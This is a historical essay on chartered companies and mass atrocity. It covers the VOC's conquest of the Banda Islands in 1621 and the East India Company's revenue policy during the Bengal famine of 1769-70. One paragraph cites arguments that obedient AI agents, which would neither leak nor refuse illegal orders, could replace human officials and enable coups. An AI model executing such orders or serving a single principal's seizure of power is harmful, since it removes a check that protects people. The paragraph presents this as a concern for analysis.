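# Chartered companies and corporate complicity in mass atrocity

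## What chartered companies were and what counts as corporate complicity

A chartered company is a company created by a sovereign's written grant, or charter. The charter usually gave the company a monopoly of some trade, and sometimes also powers now associated only with governments, such as keeping soldiers, making treaties, and judging and punishing people. From the early seventeenth century to the later nineteenth, such companies carried out much of Europe's expansion in Asia, Africa and the Americas. Some killed local people or governed them while they starved. Twentieth-century companies rarely held such powers. Those that took part in mass killing did so by using prisoners whom a regime forced to work or by selling supplies to armed men.

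Scholars usually attribute mass killing to states. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) estimated that governments murdered 169,202,000 people in the twentieth century, though the last digits are not reliable. This leaves open how to classify companies that ruled or that helped a state to kill. If a company with an army is simply a small state, its massacres belong to the history of states and need little further explanation. But they need a separate account if ownership by shareholders changed who died and why.

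### How a charter worked

The charter that founded the Dutch East India Company (the Vereenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie, or VOC) is a good example. The States General, the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic, issued it on 20 March 1602, when several Dutch firms were already sending ships to Asia. In the preamble, translated by Reynders (2009) in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, the States General invite the directors of those firms to talks and the directors agree to unite. The directors may have had little choice, since according to *The Rise of the Company-State*, a short history of the Dutch and English companies, officials attached to the Dutch state compelled the merger.

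The monopoly mattered most. For twenty-one years, nobody else from the United Provinces could sail east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Investors wanted something in return for bearing the risk of such voyages. Phillips and Sharman (2020) explain in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* that a monopoly was the easiest and cheapest thing a ruler could offer them.

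Any resident could invest any amount, but if subscriptions exceeded what the voyage needed, those with more than 30,000 guilders in the Company had to make room for others. Merchants had traditionally pooled their money for one voyage at a time, and each was liable for losses with everything he owned. A joint-stock company holds the pooled capital in a body legally separate from its owners, and limited liability means that an owner can lose only what he put in. Phillips and Sharman call the result "patient" capital. With it, a company could survive the loss of a fleet, wait out a fall in spice prices, and pay for forts and warships that would not bring returns for years. But the 1602 charter let any investor withdraw his capital after ten years, which limited how long the Company could count on it.

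The powers of government appear in the middle of the charter, among clauses on accounts and weighing fees. East of the Cape, the Company's representatives could make contracts with princes and rulers in the name of the States General to build fortifications. They could also appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. Those governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to both the States General and the Company, and the Company had to report its appointments so that the States General could ratify them. When the seventeen directors on the central board could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided.

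The state was also an investor. The Company owed 25,000 pounds for its licence, and the States General put that sum into the Company's first ten-year account, sharing profit and risk like any other participant. Yet the state could not use the Company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the Company's consent. The charter therefore has clauses that support calling the VOC an arm of the Dutch state and clauses that support calling it a private firm.

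The VOC's charter supports a right to wage war less clearly than most summaries suggest. According to *The Rise of the Company-State*, article 35 gave the Company explicit powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy. Reynders's translation contains no explicit right to wage war. It provides for forts, troops and treaties, and sets a rule for dividing captured ships after an attack by the Spanish, Portuguese or other enemies. Under that wording, the Company could justify a war of conquest against people who had not attacked it only by broadly interpreting a power to garrison and defend. The distinction would have made little practical difference in Asia because, as Phillips and Sharman note, no fleet between East Africa and the American coast was stronger than the Company's in the seventeenth century.

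The English East India Company's charter of 1600 made a group of London merchants into a single legal body. According to *The Rise of the Company-State*, it left the Company at a clear disadvantage to the Dutch in powers of war and diplomacy. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) instead describes the charter "first granted in 1600" as a delegation of sovereign authority that included the right to wage war. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the wider powers came with later grants, since the Company received new charters in 1657 and 1693.

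Charters also had time limits, at least on paper. The English East India Company's charter ran for fifteen years, and according to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the Crown could revoke it on two years' notice if the Company proved harmful to the state. Marcuzzi and Terzi consider periodic renewal the main source of government leverage over the companies, because governments could then extract concessions. They also find that governments seldom used this leverage forcefully. By the time a company's conduct had become a scandal, the state often depended on its loans, its trade and its position against foreign rivals. The test for revocation was harm to the state, so it gave no protection to the people the company governed.

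### The company-state

Philip Stern, a historian of the English East India Company, is among those who use the term "company-state" for a company that taxed, judged and kept an army in its own name. He argues that the English company both traded and ruled from early on, whereas the older view was that it traded first and ruled later. He was disputing a common assumption among historians that, in words Phillips and Sharman quote, "states are for politics, companies are for profits".

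Phillips and Sharman used the idea to compare companies, and their explanation starts with the weakness of European rulers. Around 1600 these rulers wanted to trade and conquer overseas but lacked the money, ships and administrators. They already shared sovereign rights with towns, guilds and crusading orders, so granting some to a body of merchants was not a radical change. The merchants got protection at cost, because a company with its own soldiers did not have to buy safety from anyone else and could also use those soldiers against competitors. Kings who wanted private money without giving up control mostly failed. Investors expected the crown to break its promises, as the French crown did every time, so the French, Danish and Portuguese imitations were short of capital.

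Directors in Amsterdam or London could not supervise a governor many months' sail away. The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded in furs in North America, told their agents so and left the management of trade to the agents' discretion. This complicates any question of blame, because the directors set the aims and took the profits while men overseas chose the means.

A charter gave a company the means and permission to use violence, but whether the company committed massacres depended largely on whether the people in its way could fight back and whether it needed them alive. The Hudson's Bay Company had the right to make war on indigenous peoples but relied on them for almost all its pelts. The English in India long bargained with the Mughal emperors because they had no hope of beating them. Phillips and Sharman conclude that Europeans used violence extensively where they could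 get away with it, "sometimes with genocidal effects".

Chartered companies declined from the late eighteenth century, as ruling large populations cost more than trade brought in and European states grew strong enough to conquer and govern for themselves. The VOC was bankrupt by 1800, the British Crown took over India after the rising of 1857, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its sovereign powers by 1870. Companies continued to receive concessions, however. A concession company had the sole right to exploit a territory, often with power over the people living there.

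### Three roles, and the meaning of complicity

Companies have stood in three different relations to the killing, and the differences bear on who gave the orders and who could have stopped.

In some cases the company itself governs, commanding soldiers or levying taxes, and its own officers make the decisions that kill people. Examples are the Dutch East India Company (VOC) on the Banda Islands and the English East India Company in Bengal, though the deaths in Bengal came through famine.

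In other cases, a company exploits the labor of people whom a regime holds by force and terror. The clearest example is the German chemical combine IG Farben at Auschwitz. The rubber companies of the Congo Free State fit this pattern less neatly, because a concession can give the company itself some of the power to coerce.

A company may also supply or finance the killers while its own staff take no part in the killing. Courts have heard claims that the cement maker Lafarge, the oil company Lundin and the network equipment maker Cisco helped others commit crimes.

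Complicity is the indirect responsibility a person or company bears for knowingly helping someone else commit a crime. In law it usually takes the form of aiding and abetting, which requires that someone else commit a crime and that the helper knowingly give real help. Lawyers dispute how much help is required and whether the helper must also want the crime to happen. The principle is old by the standards of international law. Rummel's *Definition of Democide* quotes the 1946 United Nations resolution that declared genocide a crime for which accomplices are also punishable.

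A company that rules and kills is the perpetrator, so "complicity" is the wrong word for its role. If anyone is complicit, it is the state that granted the charter, took its share of the profits and ignored the killing.

### Intended deaths, accepted deaths and neglect

Mass atrocity is the broadest term for what these companies did or aided. It means large-scale killing or lethal mistreatment of civilians, whether or not it meets the legal definition of genocide, which is narrower than everyday use. The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, preventing births within it, and taking away its children. Genocide can therefore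 occur without any killing. The mass killing of political opponents may not qualify, because the Convention does not cover political groups.

A company that acts for profit can commit genocide, because motive is distinct from intent. If it sets out to destroy a people because it wants their land, it still intends to destroy them. But a company that works labourers to death, and would have kept them alive if doing so cost no more, probably lacks the intent that the Genocide Convention requires, however many die.

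Rummel coined the term "democide" to cover killings that "genocide" leaves out. He defines it as "the intentional government killing of an unarmed person or people", for whatever reason. "Government" includes anyone who governs in fact, such as a warlord army holding a conquered region, and government killing includes killing by private groups that act with a government's approval, aid or acceptance. On a plain reading, a company ruling a province would count as a government, and its killings elsewhere could be attributed to the state that backed it. His total for governments therefore cannot be used to show that companies killed few people, because his definition counts some company killings as government killings.

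Rummel treats intention similarly. Besides deaths that a government designs, he includes deaths that follow from a reckless and depraved disregard for life, which he regards as intended for practical purposes. His example is the Soviet transport of prisoners to labour camps. Hundreds of thousands died on the way from heat, cold, hunger and violence, and he counts them as murdered even though the regime lost labour it wanted. He also includes famines in which the authorities withhold aid or knowingly make matters worse. He says only that deaths "may be" democide when officials purposely let deadly conditions continue and give no public warning.

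To understand how companies cause deaths, it helps to distinguish three grades: deaths they intend, deaths they accept and deaths they cause by neglect. There is still a good moral case for refusing to excuse a killer because the deaths were only a by-product. When deaths are intended, the company wants the victims gone. When it accepts deaths, it knows that a quota or ration will kill people but goes ahead because stopping would cost more. In cases of neglect, those in charge had a duty to protect people and the means to do it, but did not bother. Companies seldom gain from death itself. They gain from land, labour or money saved on food, so many of their victims probably fall into the second and third grades. Changes in prices, penalties or publicity have the best chance of saving lives in those cases, because the company has no attachment to the killing itself.

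### Why killing is usually put down to states

The state-versus-private division puts governments on one side and companies, groups and individuals on the other. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, observe that social scientists today often treat the state as the model public actor and the corporation as the model private one. People who sort perpetrators this way do so because states and companies differ in capacity, not because they think companies are harmless. Killing on a great scale takes armed men, revenue to feed them, laws or decrees that permit the killing, and a large staff that follows orders. States normally have all of these. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, quote Max Weber's definition of state power as "the monopoly over the legitimate use of force". The word "legitimate" matters most here because private people also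 kill, but ordinarily only a state can call killing a duty and jail those who refuse.

Company finances support the same side of the argument. A state can pay for a ruinous war out of taxes, but a company has to keep its military costs below its earnings or its investors suffer. The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil from 1630 and had lost it by 1653. Phillips and Sharman attribute the loss largely to powerful Amsterdam directors and shareholders who had decided that peace would be more profitable than war in this case. The pursuit of profit can therefore limit violence, but it can also encourage it when a massacre costs little and the monopoly at stake is valuable.

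According to Atal and colleagues, early modern thinkers separated the personal sphere of individuals from a political sphere of organisations, in which corporations competed with states as equals. Thomas Hobbes feared corporations as "lesser Commonwealths in the belly of the greater", and Edmund Burke called the English East India Company "a state in the guise of a merchant". A defender of the division between states and companies can fairly argue that the company-states confirm the rule because they killed with powers that states had lent them, but this argument assumes a boundary that people at the time did not draw.

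The question has come back because of obedient AI, meaning a system that reliably does what its principal (the person or body whose instructions it follows) intends, whether or not the order is moral. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak similarly worries that AI agents, unlike human officials, would neither leak nor disobey an illegal order. Both arguments mostly concern governments, but companies build these systems and often run them, and a large enough obedient staff is one of the things only states were supposed to have.

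## The Dutch East India Company and the destruction of Banda, 1609–1621

The Banda Islands lie about two thousand kilometres east of Java, in present-day Indonesia. When Europeans first reached them in the sixteenth century, nutmeg trees grew nowhere else. The fruit yields two spices, nutmeg from the seed and mace from the skin around it. *Slavery and the perkeniersstelsel on the Banda Islands in the 1690's* (Berends, 2020) gives the area of the whole group as 172 square kilometres. The Dutch later grew nutmeg on only three of the islands, which together cover 46 square kilometres. In 1621 the VOC conquered Lontor, the largest island, and most of the people of the archipelago died, fled or became slaves. The Company planned the campaign, carried it out with its own ships and hired men, and owned the land afterwards.

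### Why a nutmeg monopoly meant controlling the islands

Nutmeg was shipped from only a handful of harbours, so a buyer who kept everyone else away from them could set the price in Europe. Pepper grew in too many places for one buyer to corner the supply. According to Berends, the VOC sold its nutmeg in 1641 for 5,335 per cent of what it had paid, and its mace for 1,072 per cent, compared with 270 per cent for pepper. These figures exclude the cost of ships, forts and garrisons. Nutmeg was a major source of income even though the quantities were small, at about 386,000 pounds that year compared with 5.7 million pounds of pepper.

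A single village that kept selling to other buyers could undermine the arrangement, and the Bandanese had good reason to do so because Javanese merchants brought them rice and Indian cloth in exchange for spices. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (van Ittersum 2016) explains that the islanders produced little of their own food by the time the first Europeans came. A village that sold only to the Dutch would have to rely on them for food, at prices the Dutch set.

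Artus Gijsels, a Company official on Ambon, in the neighbouring clove islands, saw prices rise as the Company kept foreign traders out. When he arrived, those traders sold a last of rice (about 1,250 kilograms) for 20 reals or less. The Company later charged 50 or 60, and the price of cloth rose from 10 reals to 30 or 40. *Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) quotes these prices and adds that the VOC did not have enough ships to replace the traders it was driving away. If prices on Banda rose in the same way, its people could hardly afford to keep any exclusive contract their leaders had signed.

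### The contracts, 1609–1616

In April 1608 the Company's directors, the Heeren XVII (Lords Seventeen), sent new instructions to Pieter Verhoef, an admiral already on his way to Asia. They expected a peace or truce with Spain and wanted treaties and forts in place first. Verhoef was to build the forts "with the consent of the Indians" and keep the trade for the Company alone. The directors evidently preferred consent, but his orders, as Macmillan's *Merchant Kings* quotes them, were also to win the clove and nutmeg islands "either by treaty or by force".

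Verhoef reached the island of Neira in April 1609 with more than a thousand fighting men. Van Ittersum writes that the Bandanese reluctantly agreed to a fort because they feared violence if they refused. Mostert writes that the Dutch started building without permission from the orangkaya, the trading aristocrats who negotiated for the villages. Verhoef's men drove the people of Neira away and began building the fort. In May the Bandanese invited him to negotiate and asked him to leave his soldiers behind. They ambushed and killed him, along with several members of his council, and about forty more Dutchmen died over the following days. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who would command the conquest of 1621, was in the islands that year as a junior merchant.

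Verhoef's successor, Simon Hoen, went to war and on 10 August obtained a treaty that gave the VOC the entire harvest of nutmeg and mace. The islanders could buy rice from Javanese merchants only if the Dutch governor agreed, so the Company, now their only customer, also controlled their food. The orangkaya of Ai and Run had taken no part in the treaty, although Hoen claimed to have made it with those of all the islands. Opponents of the Company who had fled from Neira and elsewhere carried on the fight from Ai and Run.

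The legal basis for such a war was weak. In Reynders's translation, the charter gives no explicit right of conquest, but it allows the Company to make good its losses by whatever means were "most appropriate" if anyone cheated or mistreated its people. A commander could read that as permission to punish a broken contract. Company commanders also carried commissions from Maurice of Nassau, the stadtholder (chief officer) of Holland and Zeeland. When Hoen ordered an English captain to leave Neira in 1609, he relied on that commission and on the fact of conquest. In Asia, the Company therefore improvised much of its authority to make war from documents written for other purposes.

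English merchants added to the danger by buying nutmeg and promising the Bandanese help against the Dutch, which they rarely delivered. In 1616 the Dutch conquered Ai. A contract of 3 May that year, translated in *Treaties, Trade and Violence*, covered several islands including Run. It forbade sales to the English, French, Javanese, Malays, Makassarese or anyone else, and obliged the Bandanese to help recover spices that had gone astray, "with violence or otherwise". In December the people of Run, seeking a protector, promised all their spices to the English in perpetuity and became subjects of James I. The VOC regarded each such promise as another breach of contract.

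### What the directors wanted

The policy behind the conquest was older than Coen's command, although his name dominates its history, partly because both his biographers and his critics made him the central figure. In letters of September and November 1614, the directors set out a detailed programme for keeping foreign and Asian merchants out of the Spice Islands. On 30 April and 6 May 1615, they advised the Company to exterminate the Bandanese and destroy their large vessels if they resisted. They also advised it to move the people of Ai and Run, who would not stop trading with foreigners, to other islands and destroy their nutmeg trees. This advice was conditional and came almost six years before the conquest, but it came from the men who appointed Coen and shows that he did not invent the idea of emptying the islands.

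In a 1614 paper, Coen told the directors that a spice monopoly could not depend on Asian rulers unless the Company had enough military power to compel them. The Western Australian Museum quotes him as saying that "we cannot carry trade without war nor war without trade".

Some of his colleagues disagreed. Laurens Reael, his predecessor as governor-general (the Company's highest office in Asia), thought too strict a monopoly would turn useful allies into enemies, and doubted that the Company had either the right or the strength to enforce one. Steven van der Hagen, governor of Ambon, reported that people in the clove districts would much rather lose the Dutch than the Asian traders. Gijsels called the policy "usury" that God would not bless. He also argued that the VOC's ships were bigger and needed fewer hands, so with good relations in the rice-growing regions it could have undersold its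 rivals and driven them out of the market. If he was right, the Company had a profitable alternative to force.

However, these men were arguing mainly about cloves and Ambon. Gijsels thought that the Bandanese were a "heap of scoundrels" and that war against them was necessary. According to Mostert, Van Ittersum finds that Reael and Coen wanted much the same thing for Banda. All three critics had left Asia by the time Coen decided on his campaign.

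Rivalry with the English probably affected the timing. Coen detested a 1619 treaty between the two companies' governments that entitled the English to a third of the spice crop in return for a third of the cost of the forts. Complete control of the islands would keep the English from gaining a foothold there. Berends notes that Vincent Loth, a historian of the islands, sees the conflict between the companies as the reason for the attack.

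### The conquest of Lontor

Coen left Batavia (now Jakarta), the Company's headquarters in Asia, at the very end of 1620. Mostert counts fifteen large ships, thirty-nine small sailing vessels and 1,655 men, the largest force the Company had yet assembled. Van Ittersum gives sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers.

On the way, the fleet stopped at Ambon, where Tepil, leader of the small state of Hitu, offered to mediate. He was an old ally of the Dutch, and the Bandanese had once helped his people against the Portuguese. Coen replied that he had seen enough of the "treacherous agreements" the Bandanese made, though he let Tepil come along on his own account. Tepil visited Lontor several times. The orangkaya would not accept a Dutch fort there, and in the end they told him they saw no choice but to fight.

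After some days of intense fighting, the Company held the south-western half of Lontor. Most communities surrendered, but many people went up into the mountains and fortified themselves. The Dutch then began to suspect that the Bandanese leaders were planning a surprise attack. Coen seized all the orangkaya he could find, forty-seven men, and had them tortured until they confessed. Confessions obtained under torture are no evidence that the plot existed. Three of the men died during the interrogations, and Japanese mercenaries in the Company's service executed the other forty-four. Van Ittersum gives a slightly different figure of forty-eight captured, tried and executed. The Company also shipped nearly eight hundred of the orangkaya's relatives, including old people and children, to Batavia and put them to work as slaves.

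Hunger probably killed more people than the soldiers did. The rainy season made it hard to campaign in the mountains, so Company officials isolated the interior as best they could and waited. When soldiers went in, they found that thousands had died of starvation and disease. The officials may not have wanted every one of these deaths, but they knew that the islands depended on imported food and that the Company was keeping it out, so at the least they accepted that people would die.

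Company letters also describe stronger resistance than the usual account does. *The Perkeniersstelsel* (Hsu 2021) shows that Martinus Sonck, the governor in charge of hunting down the remaining islanders, kept losing men. The Bandanese knew the terrain, had boats hidden in the mountains, and carried muskets, some of which VOC soldiers and sailors had sold them. By July 1621 Sonck had given up on catching them all and was trying to drive them off the island instead.

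### How many people died

The usual figures are 15,000 inhabitants before the conquest and about 1,000 afterwards. It is easy to assume that the difference, 14,000, is the number murdered. Marjolein van Pagee, a Dutch historian who has written a book on the conquest, said in an interview, Arcadia's *Banda* (2021), that she had initially assumed this herself.

Both original numbers are poorly supported. Hsu traces the 15,000 to a 1599 report, written when the Dutch had just arrived and relied on interpreters, and notes that it may include merchants waiting for the monsoon to change. Years of war and blockade followed, so the islands probably held fewer people by 1621. For the 1,000 survivors, Hsu criticises Willard Hanna's 1978 history, which gives no source. Berends cites an 1854 article for the same two numbers, so the estimate predates Hanna's book, though this does not show that it came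 from a count.

| Group | Figure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants before the conquest | About 15,000 | Dates from 1599 and may include visiting merchants |
| Orangkaya executed | 44 (Mostert) or 48 (van Ittersum) | Three more died during interrogation, by Mostert's account |
| Killed or captured by the Company | 1,200 (Coen) or 1,615 (Sonck) | Combines the dead with prisoners |
| Relatives enslaved in Batavia | Nearly 800 | Probably overlaps with the captured |
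| Dead of hunger and disease | "Thousands" | Nobody counted them |
| Refugees taken to Makassar | Roughly 1,500 by 1624–1625 | Reports may overlap, and they leave out people who went elsewhere |
| Remaining on the islands | About 1,000 | No known count, and Sonck's own estimates kept changing |

Hsu uses the low figures from Coen and Sonck to question whether the Company nearly exterminated the Bandanese. Those figures are not enough to support that doubt, because both men were reporting in 1621 on people the Company had killed or caught, and their totals are unlikely to include those who starved out of sight in the mountains. If the population estimate of 15,000 is right, subtracting Sonck's 1,615, the 1,500 refugees in Makassar and the 1,000 who stayed leaves almost 11,000 people unaccounted for. Some starved and others escaped to Seram, the Kei Islands or Aru. No surviving record shows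 how many died and how many escaped, so any exact death toll is a guess. A reasonable estimate is several thousand dead, most of them from hunger and disease.

### Plantations worked by slaves

The Company now had its monopoly, but far fewer people were left to pick the nutmeg. As on Ai after 1616, it divided the good land on Lontor into plots, or *perken*, and gave them to European tenants called perkeniers, many of them its own former soldiers. The VOC kept ownership of the plots, initially assigned each one about twenty to thirty slaves, supplied the tenants with scarce goods and bought the whole crop at a fixed price. The islands had 2,190 slaves in 1636 and more than four thousand by the end of the eighteenth century, when they made up three quarters of the population. Epidemics, natural disasters and hard living conditions killed so many that the plantations needed new slaves every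 year.

The system took time to work as Coen had intended. Hsu finds that slaves were scarce throughout the 1620s and that in 1628 weeds and vines covered several of the plots. In 1622 some Bandanese who had fled to Seram came back, worn out by producing sago, and the Company gave them the status of freedmen. Enslaved Bandanese also worked on the plantations and, according to Hsu, produced more than any other labourers. In the 1630s the Company still tried to move them to Batavia, though this made little commercial sense. Hsu attributes this to the officials' attachment to a familiar model of plantation slavery.

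For most of the first twenty years after the conquest, there was too much nutmeg. The Company's accounts for Banda showed a loss of 50,714 guilders in 1632, since the mark-up appeared only when the spice reached Europe. The conquest gave the Company control of the price but caused it trouble elsewhere. Coen noted with some satisfaction that the victory had spread fear through Ambon and beyond. But the leaders who mattered most to the clove trade stayed away from the assembly he had called, apparently afraid of sharing the orangkaya's fate. Mostert shows how refugees, suspicion and smuggling then weakened the Company's hold on cloves, until by 1625 shipments to the Netherlands had dried up.

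### Reactions in the Dutch Republic

The directors' criticism was mild. In April 1622 they wrote that the Company should have punished the Bandanese by gentler means, and that harshness would win awe but no goodwill, though they also thought it would serve as an example to others. The Company kept its monopoly when the charter's term ran out in 1623, and Coen served a second term as governor-general from 1627 to 1629. In a letter of 1630, after his death, the directors conceded that he had been rather too zealous.

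Other Dutchmen were more disturbed. Two manuscript reports of 1622, which van Ittersum thinks came from one or more senior Company servants back from Asia, deplored Coen's "cruel procedures", including the beheading of the orangkaya and the treatment of Bandanese prisoners in Jakarta. One warned of bad publicity for the VOC. The Dutch had spent years denouncing Spanish tyranny in the Americas, and readers might ask how Coen's rule on Banda was any different. The provincial government of Utrecht received a copy of the other report that November. The story also appeared in print as *Vvaerachtich verhael, van 'tgeene inde eylanden van Banda, in Oost-Indien* ("True story of what happened in the Banda Islands in the East Indies"). People in the Republic could therefore soon learn what the Company had done, mostly from its own men, but too late to save anyone on Lontor, and the plantations stayed.

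The argument over Coen lasted for centuries. In the nineteenth century the archivist J. K. J. de Jonge wrote of an "indelible bloodstain" on his reputation. Two Dutch writers defended him during the German occupation of the Netherlands, claiming that everything he did was lawful by the standards of his time. As van Ittersum observes, they ignored the objections of Coen's contemporaries.

### The dispute over the word "genocide"

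*Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023), Frank Dhont's chapter in *The Cambridge World History of Genocide*, uses the word "genocide" without reservation. According to Dhont, Coen's order to capture the whole archipelago caused a genocide that destroyed Bandanese civilisation there.

Van Pagee uses it too, but argues that the Bandanese survived. She says in the Arcadia interview that Coen and other officials had discussed killing all the Bandanese, or at least their leaders, before 1621. By 2024, she was describing a genocidal attempt that failed (van Pagee, *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, 2024). Three descendants of Bandanese families had told her that their ancestors left under a king before the conquest, in a planned migration they call *hijrah*, an Islamic term. The migrants took books of their history with them, and their community is still centred on the Kei Islands.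 The Jakarta Post's *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre* (2024) presented this survival as the book's main discovery.

Van Pagee accuses other historians of falsifying the past by leaving out the Bandanese who survived. She is right that many accounts mention them only in passing, but her charge of falsification goes too far, because Hanna had already written in 1978 that some Bandanese reached Seram, Kei and Aru. Dutch records of refugees support the claim that some survived, but the evidence that they left in an orderly way before 1621 is mainly the community's own tradition.

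Among other historians, Van Ittersum writes of "ethnic cleansing" and Mostert of depopulation. Hsu rejects both "massacre" and "genocide", citing the low death counts, the people who cooperated with the Company and those who returned. These facts bear on how many died and how complete the destruction was, but they do not settle whether it was genocide. The legal test is intent to destroy a people, even in part, so an attempt that leaves survivors can still qualify. The Genocide Convention does not legally apply to Coen, but its definition can be used to assess his actions.

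The stronger reason to doubt that this was genocide concerns intent. The Company accepted the surrender of villages, came to prefer expelling people to pursuing them, and gave returning refugees the status of freedmen. An organisation bent on killing every Bandanese would not have done these things. But the directors had advised in 1615 that a population that resisted should be exterminated, and the Company executed nearly all the leaders in Coen's hands, enslaved their families and blockaded people who had no food. There is strong evidence that the Company meant to end the Bandanese as a self-governing people on their own islands. The evidence that it meant to kill a substantial part of them is weaker, though far from negligible, and a reader who finds the directors' letters of 1615 decisive has good reason to call the destruction of Banda genocide.

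## The English East India Company in Bengal and the famine of 1769–1770

The English East India Company made its money from the people of Bengal, a rich province around the lower Ganges, first by buying their goods and later by taxing their land. Their deaths cost it money, so it had no reason to want the province depopulated. Four years after the Company took over the taxes, the main rice crop failed in a drought, and somewhere between one million and ten million people died. The Company did not cause the drought, but it kept collecting revenue from starving people and raised its demand for the following year.

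### From trading post to tax collector

The Company acquired its powers of war in stages. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, explains that from 1600 it could fight with the Crown's ships. From 1661 it could also raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian peoples. In Bengal it also needed the Mughal emperor's permission. In 1717 it won an exemption from customs duties there in exchange for an annual payment, and a decade later the province supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade.

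Siraj ud-Daulah, who became nawab (governor) of Bengal in 1756, disliked the exemption and the Company's growing power, and he seized its base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town and then went to war to remove the nawab. Indian bankers and merchants joined the plot, as Morrisette (2010) explains in *No Occasion for Coffins*, and so did Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive's much smaller force won while thousands of the nawab's troops stood and watched, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

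A later nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to recover control with help from the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam II. The Company's army defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect their land revenue.

Under the Mughals, one official had commanded the army and kept order while another, the diwan, ran taxation and civil justice. The Company now took the diwan's place and left the nawab nominally in charge of the rest. It owed the emperor 26 lakh rupees a year (2.6 million, or about £260,000), and according to *Indian Finance* it was to spend the remaining revenue on administering the three provinces. The directors in London wanted a narrower job. In May 1766 they wrote that the diwan's traditional role, which included paying for the army and the nawab's government, was "not the office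 we wish to execute".

Until 1772 Indian officials under a minister, Muhammad Reza Khan, did most of the administrative work. They assessed the crops, collected the taxes and ran the rural courts and police. The Company set the amount they had to collect and kept control of the soldiers. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects and an army of fifty thousand men.

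### Did the Company think its power was its own?

To learn whether the Company regarded this power as borrowed, Swati Srivastava used the records of all 16,740 meetings that its directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. "Sovereignty" was not yet a settled word, so instead of relying on searches for it, she counted the agenda items in each year from 1750 to 1775 in which the directors claimed rights that amounted to sovereign authority. The count rose around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch and again after the grant of the diwani. It was highest in 1773, when Parliament moved to regulate the Company.

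Srivastava concludes that the Company came to treat its authority as its own right rather than a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament. She thinks war drove the change. Each peace negotiation forced Company officials to state what they ruled and what gave them the right to rule it, which in Bengal was conquest and a Mughal grant. When a rival company threatened them in 1698, the directors had petitioned Parliament in defence of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but their petitions in the 1770s mentioned only rights.

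The minutes are good evidence that the directors claimed more, but weaker evidence that they had changed their minds. As early as the 1680s they held that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales, and in 1689 they wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Their later petitions still relied on the charter. The petitions also date from a time when a bill threatened the directors' control over appointments, and any owner facing that threat would have appealed to rights.

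In 1767 the Company's directors argued that neither the public nor the government was entitled to a share of Bengal's territorial revenue. Parliament disputed this, and the two sides agreed that the Company would pay the state £400,000 a year, without deciding who owned Bengal. When the rains failed two years later, the British state therefore had an income from the Company that depended partly on Bengal's taxes.

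### From crop failure to famine

Lower Bengal had a small harvest of pulses in spring, a rice harvest in autumn and its main rice harvest in December. Hunter (1868) used the Company's manuscript letters to reconstruct the failure of these crops in *The Annals of Rural Bengal*. Part of the 1768 rice crop was lost and prices rose, but the Company still enforced the land tax rigorously. Its Resident (representative) at the nawab's court wrote in February 1769 that the revenues "were never so closely collected before".

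In September 1769 the rains stopped early, just as the Company's governing Council in Calcutta was promising grain to Madras. An Indian official at Bishnupur reported that the rice fields looked like dried straw. On 23 November the Council warned the directors of a famine that nothing could relieve for six months, and said it had ordered a six-month stock of grain for the army. The governor, Harry Verelst, did not sign the letter and left office in December. On 4 February 1770 the Council, now under his successor, reported that it had "not yet found any failure in the revenue".

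The spring crop was poor. By 9 May the Council was writing that more than a third of the people of Purnea, a northern district, had died and that the misery was as great elsewhere. Peasants sold their cattle and tools, ate their seed grain, and sold their children until nobody would buy them. In June the Resident reported that the living were eating the dead. Smallpox had reached Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, in March and killed the nawab in his palace.

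Good rice harvests followed in September and December 1770, and on 24 December the Council told the directors that the scarcity was over. The Council's letters report plentiful crops in each year from 1771 to 1773, although the Environment & Society Portal extends the famine to 1773. During those years there were still too few people to work the land.

### Revenue in the famine years

When a harvest failed, rulers at that time commonly waived part of the peasants' tax and advanced them money. Local officials repeatedly asked the Council to do both in 1769–70, but it seldom agreed. The Council told the directors that it had waived 2.5 or 3 lakh rupees (£25,000 to £30,000) of tax for the district of Burdwan. According to Hunter, the real figure was £8,218, and the district had to repay it at the start of the next year.

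Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported to the directors on 3 November of that year and used the revenue of 1768–69 as his standard. The main figures, from his letter and others that Hunter used, are these:

| Revenue year, from April | Land revenue | Condition of the province |
|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | £1,525,485 collected | Partial crop failure and high prices |
| 1769–70 | £1,314,914 collected, after £65,355 of the demand was written off | Main rice crop lost, with mass deaths by spring |
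| 1770–71 | £1,524,567 demanded | Worst months of the famine, then good harvests |
| By late 1772 | Collections back to the 1768–69 level | A third of the people dead, by Hastings's estimate, and farmland abandoned |

In the year the crop failed, the Company wrote off less than 5 per cent of its revenue demand. Collections fell by about 14 per cent from the previous year, partly because the Company had already set the demand below that year's receipts. In April 1770, on Muhammad Reza Khan's advice, the Council added 10 per cent to the demand for the coming year. This raised the demand on a starving province almost exactly to what the Company had collected in 1768–69, a normal year's revenue.

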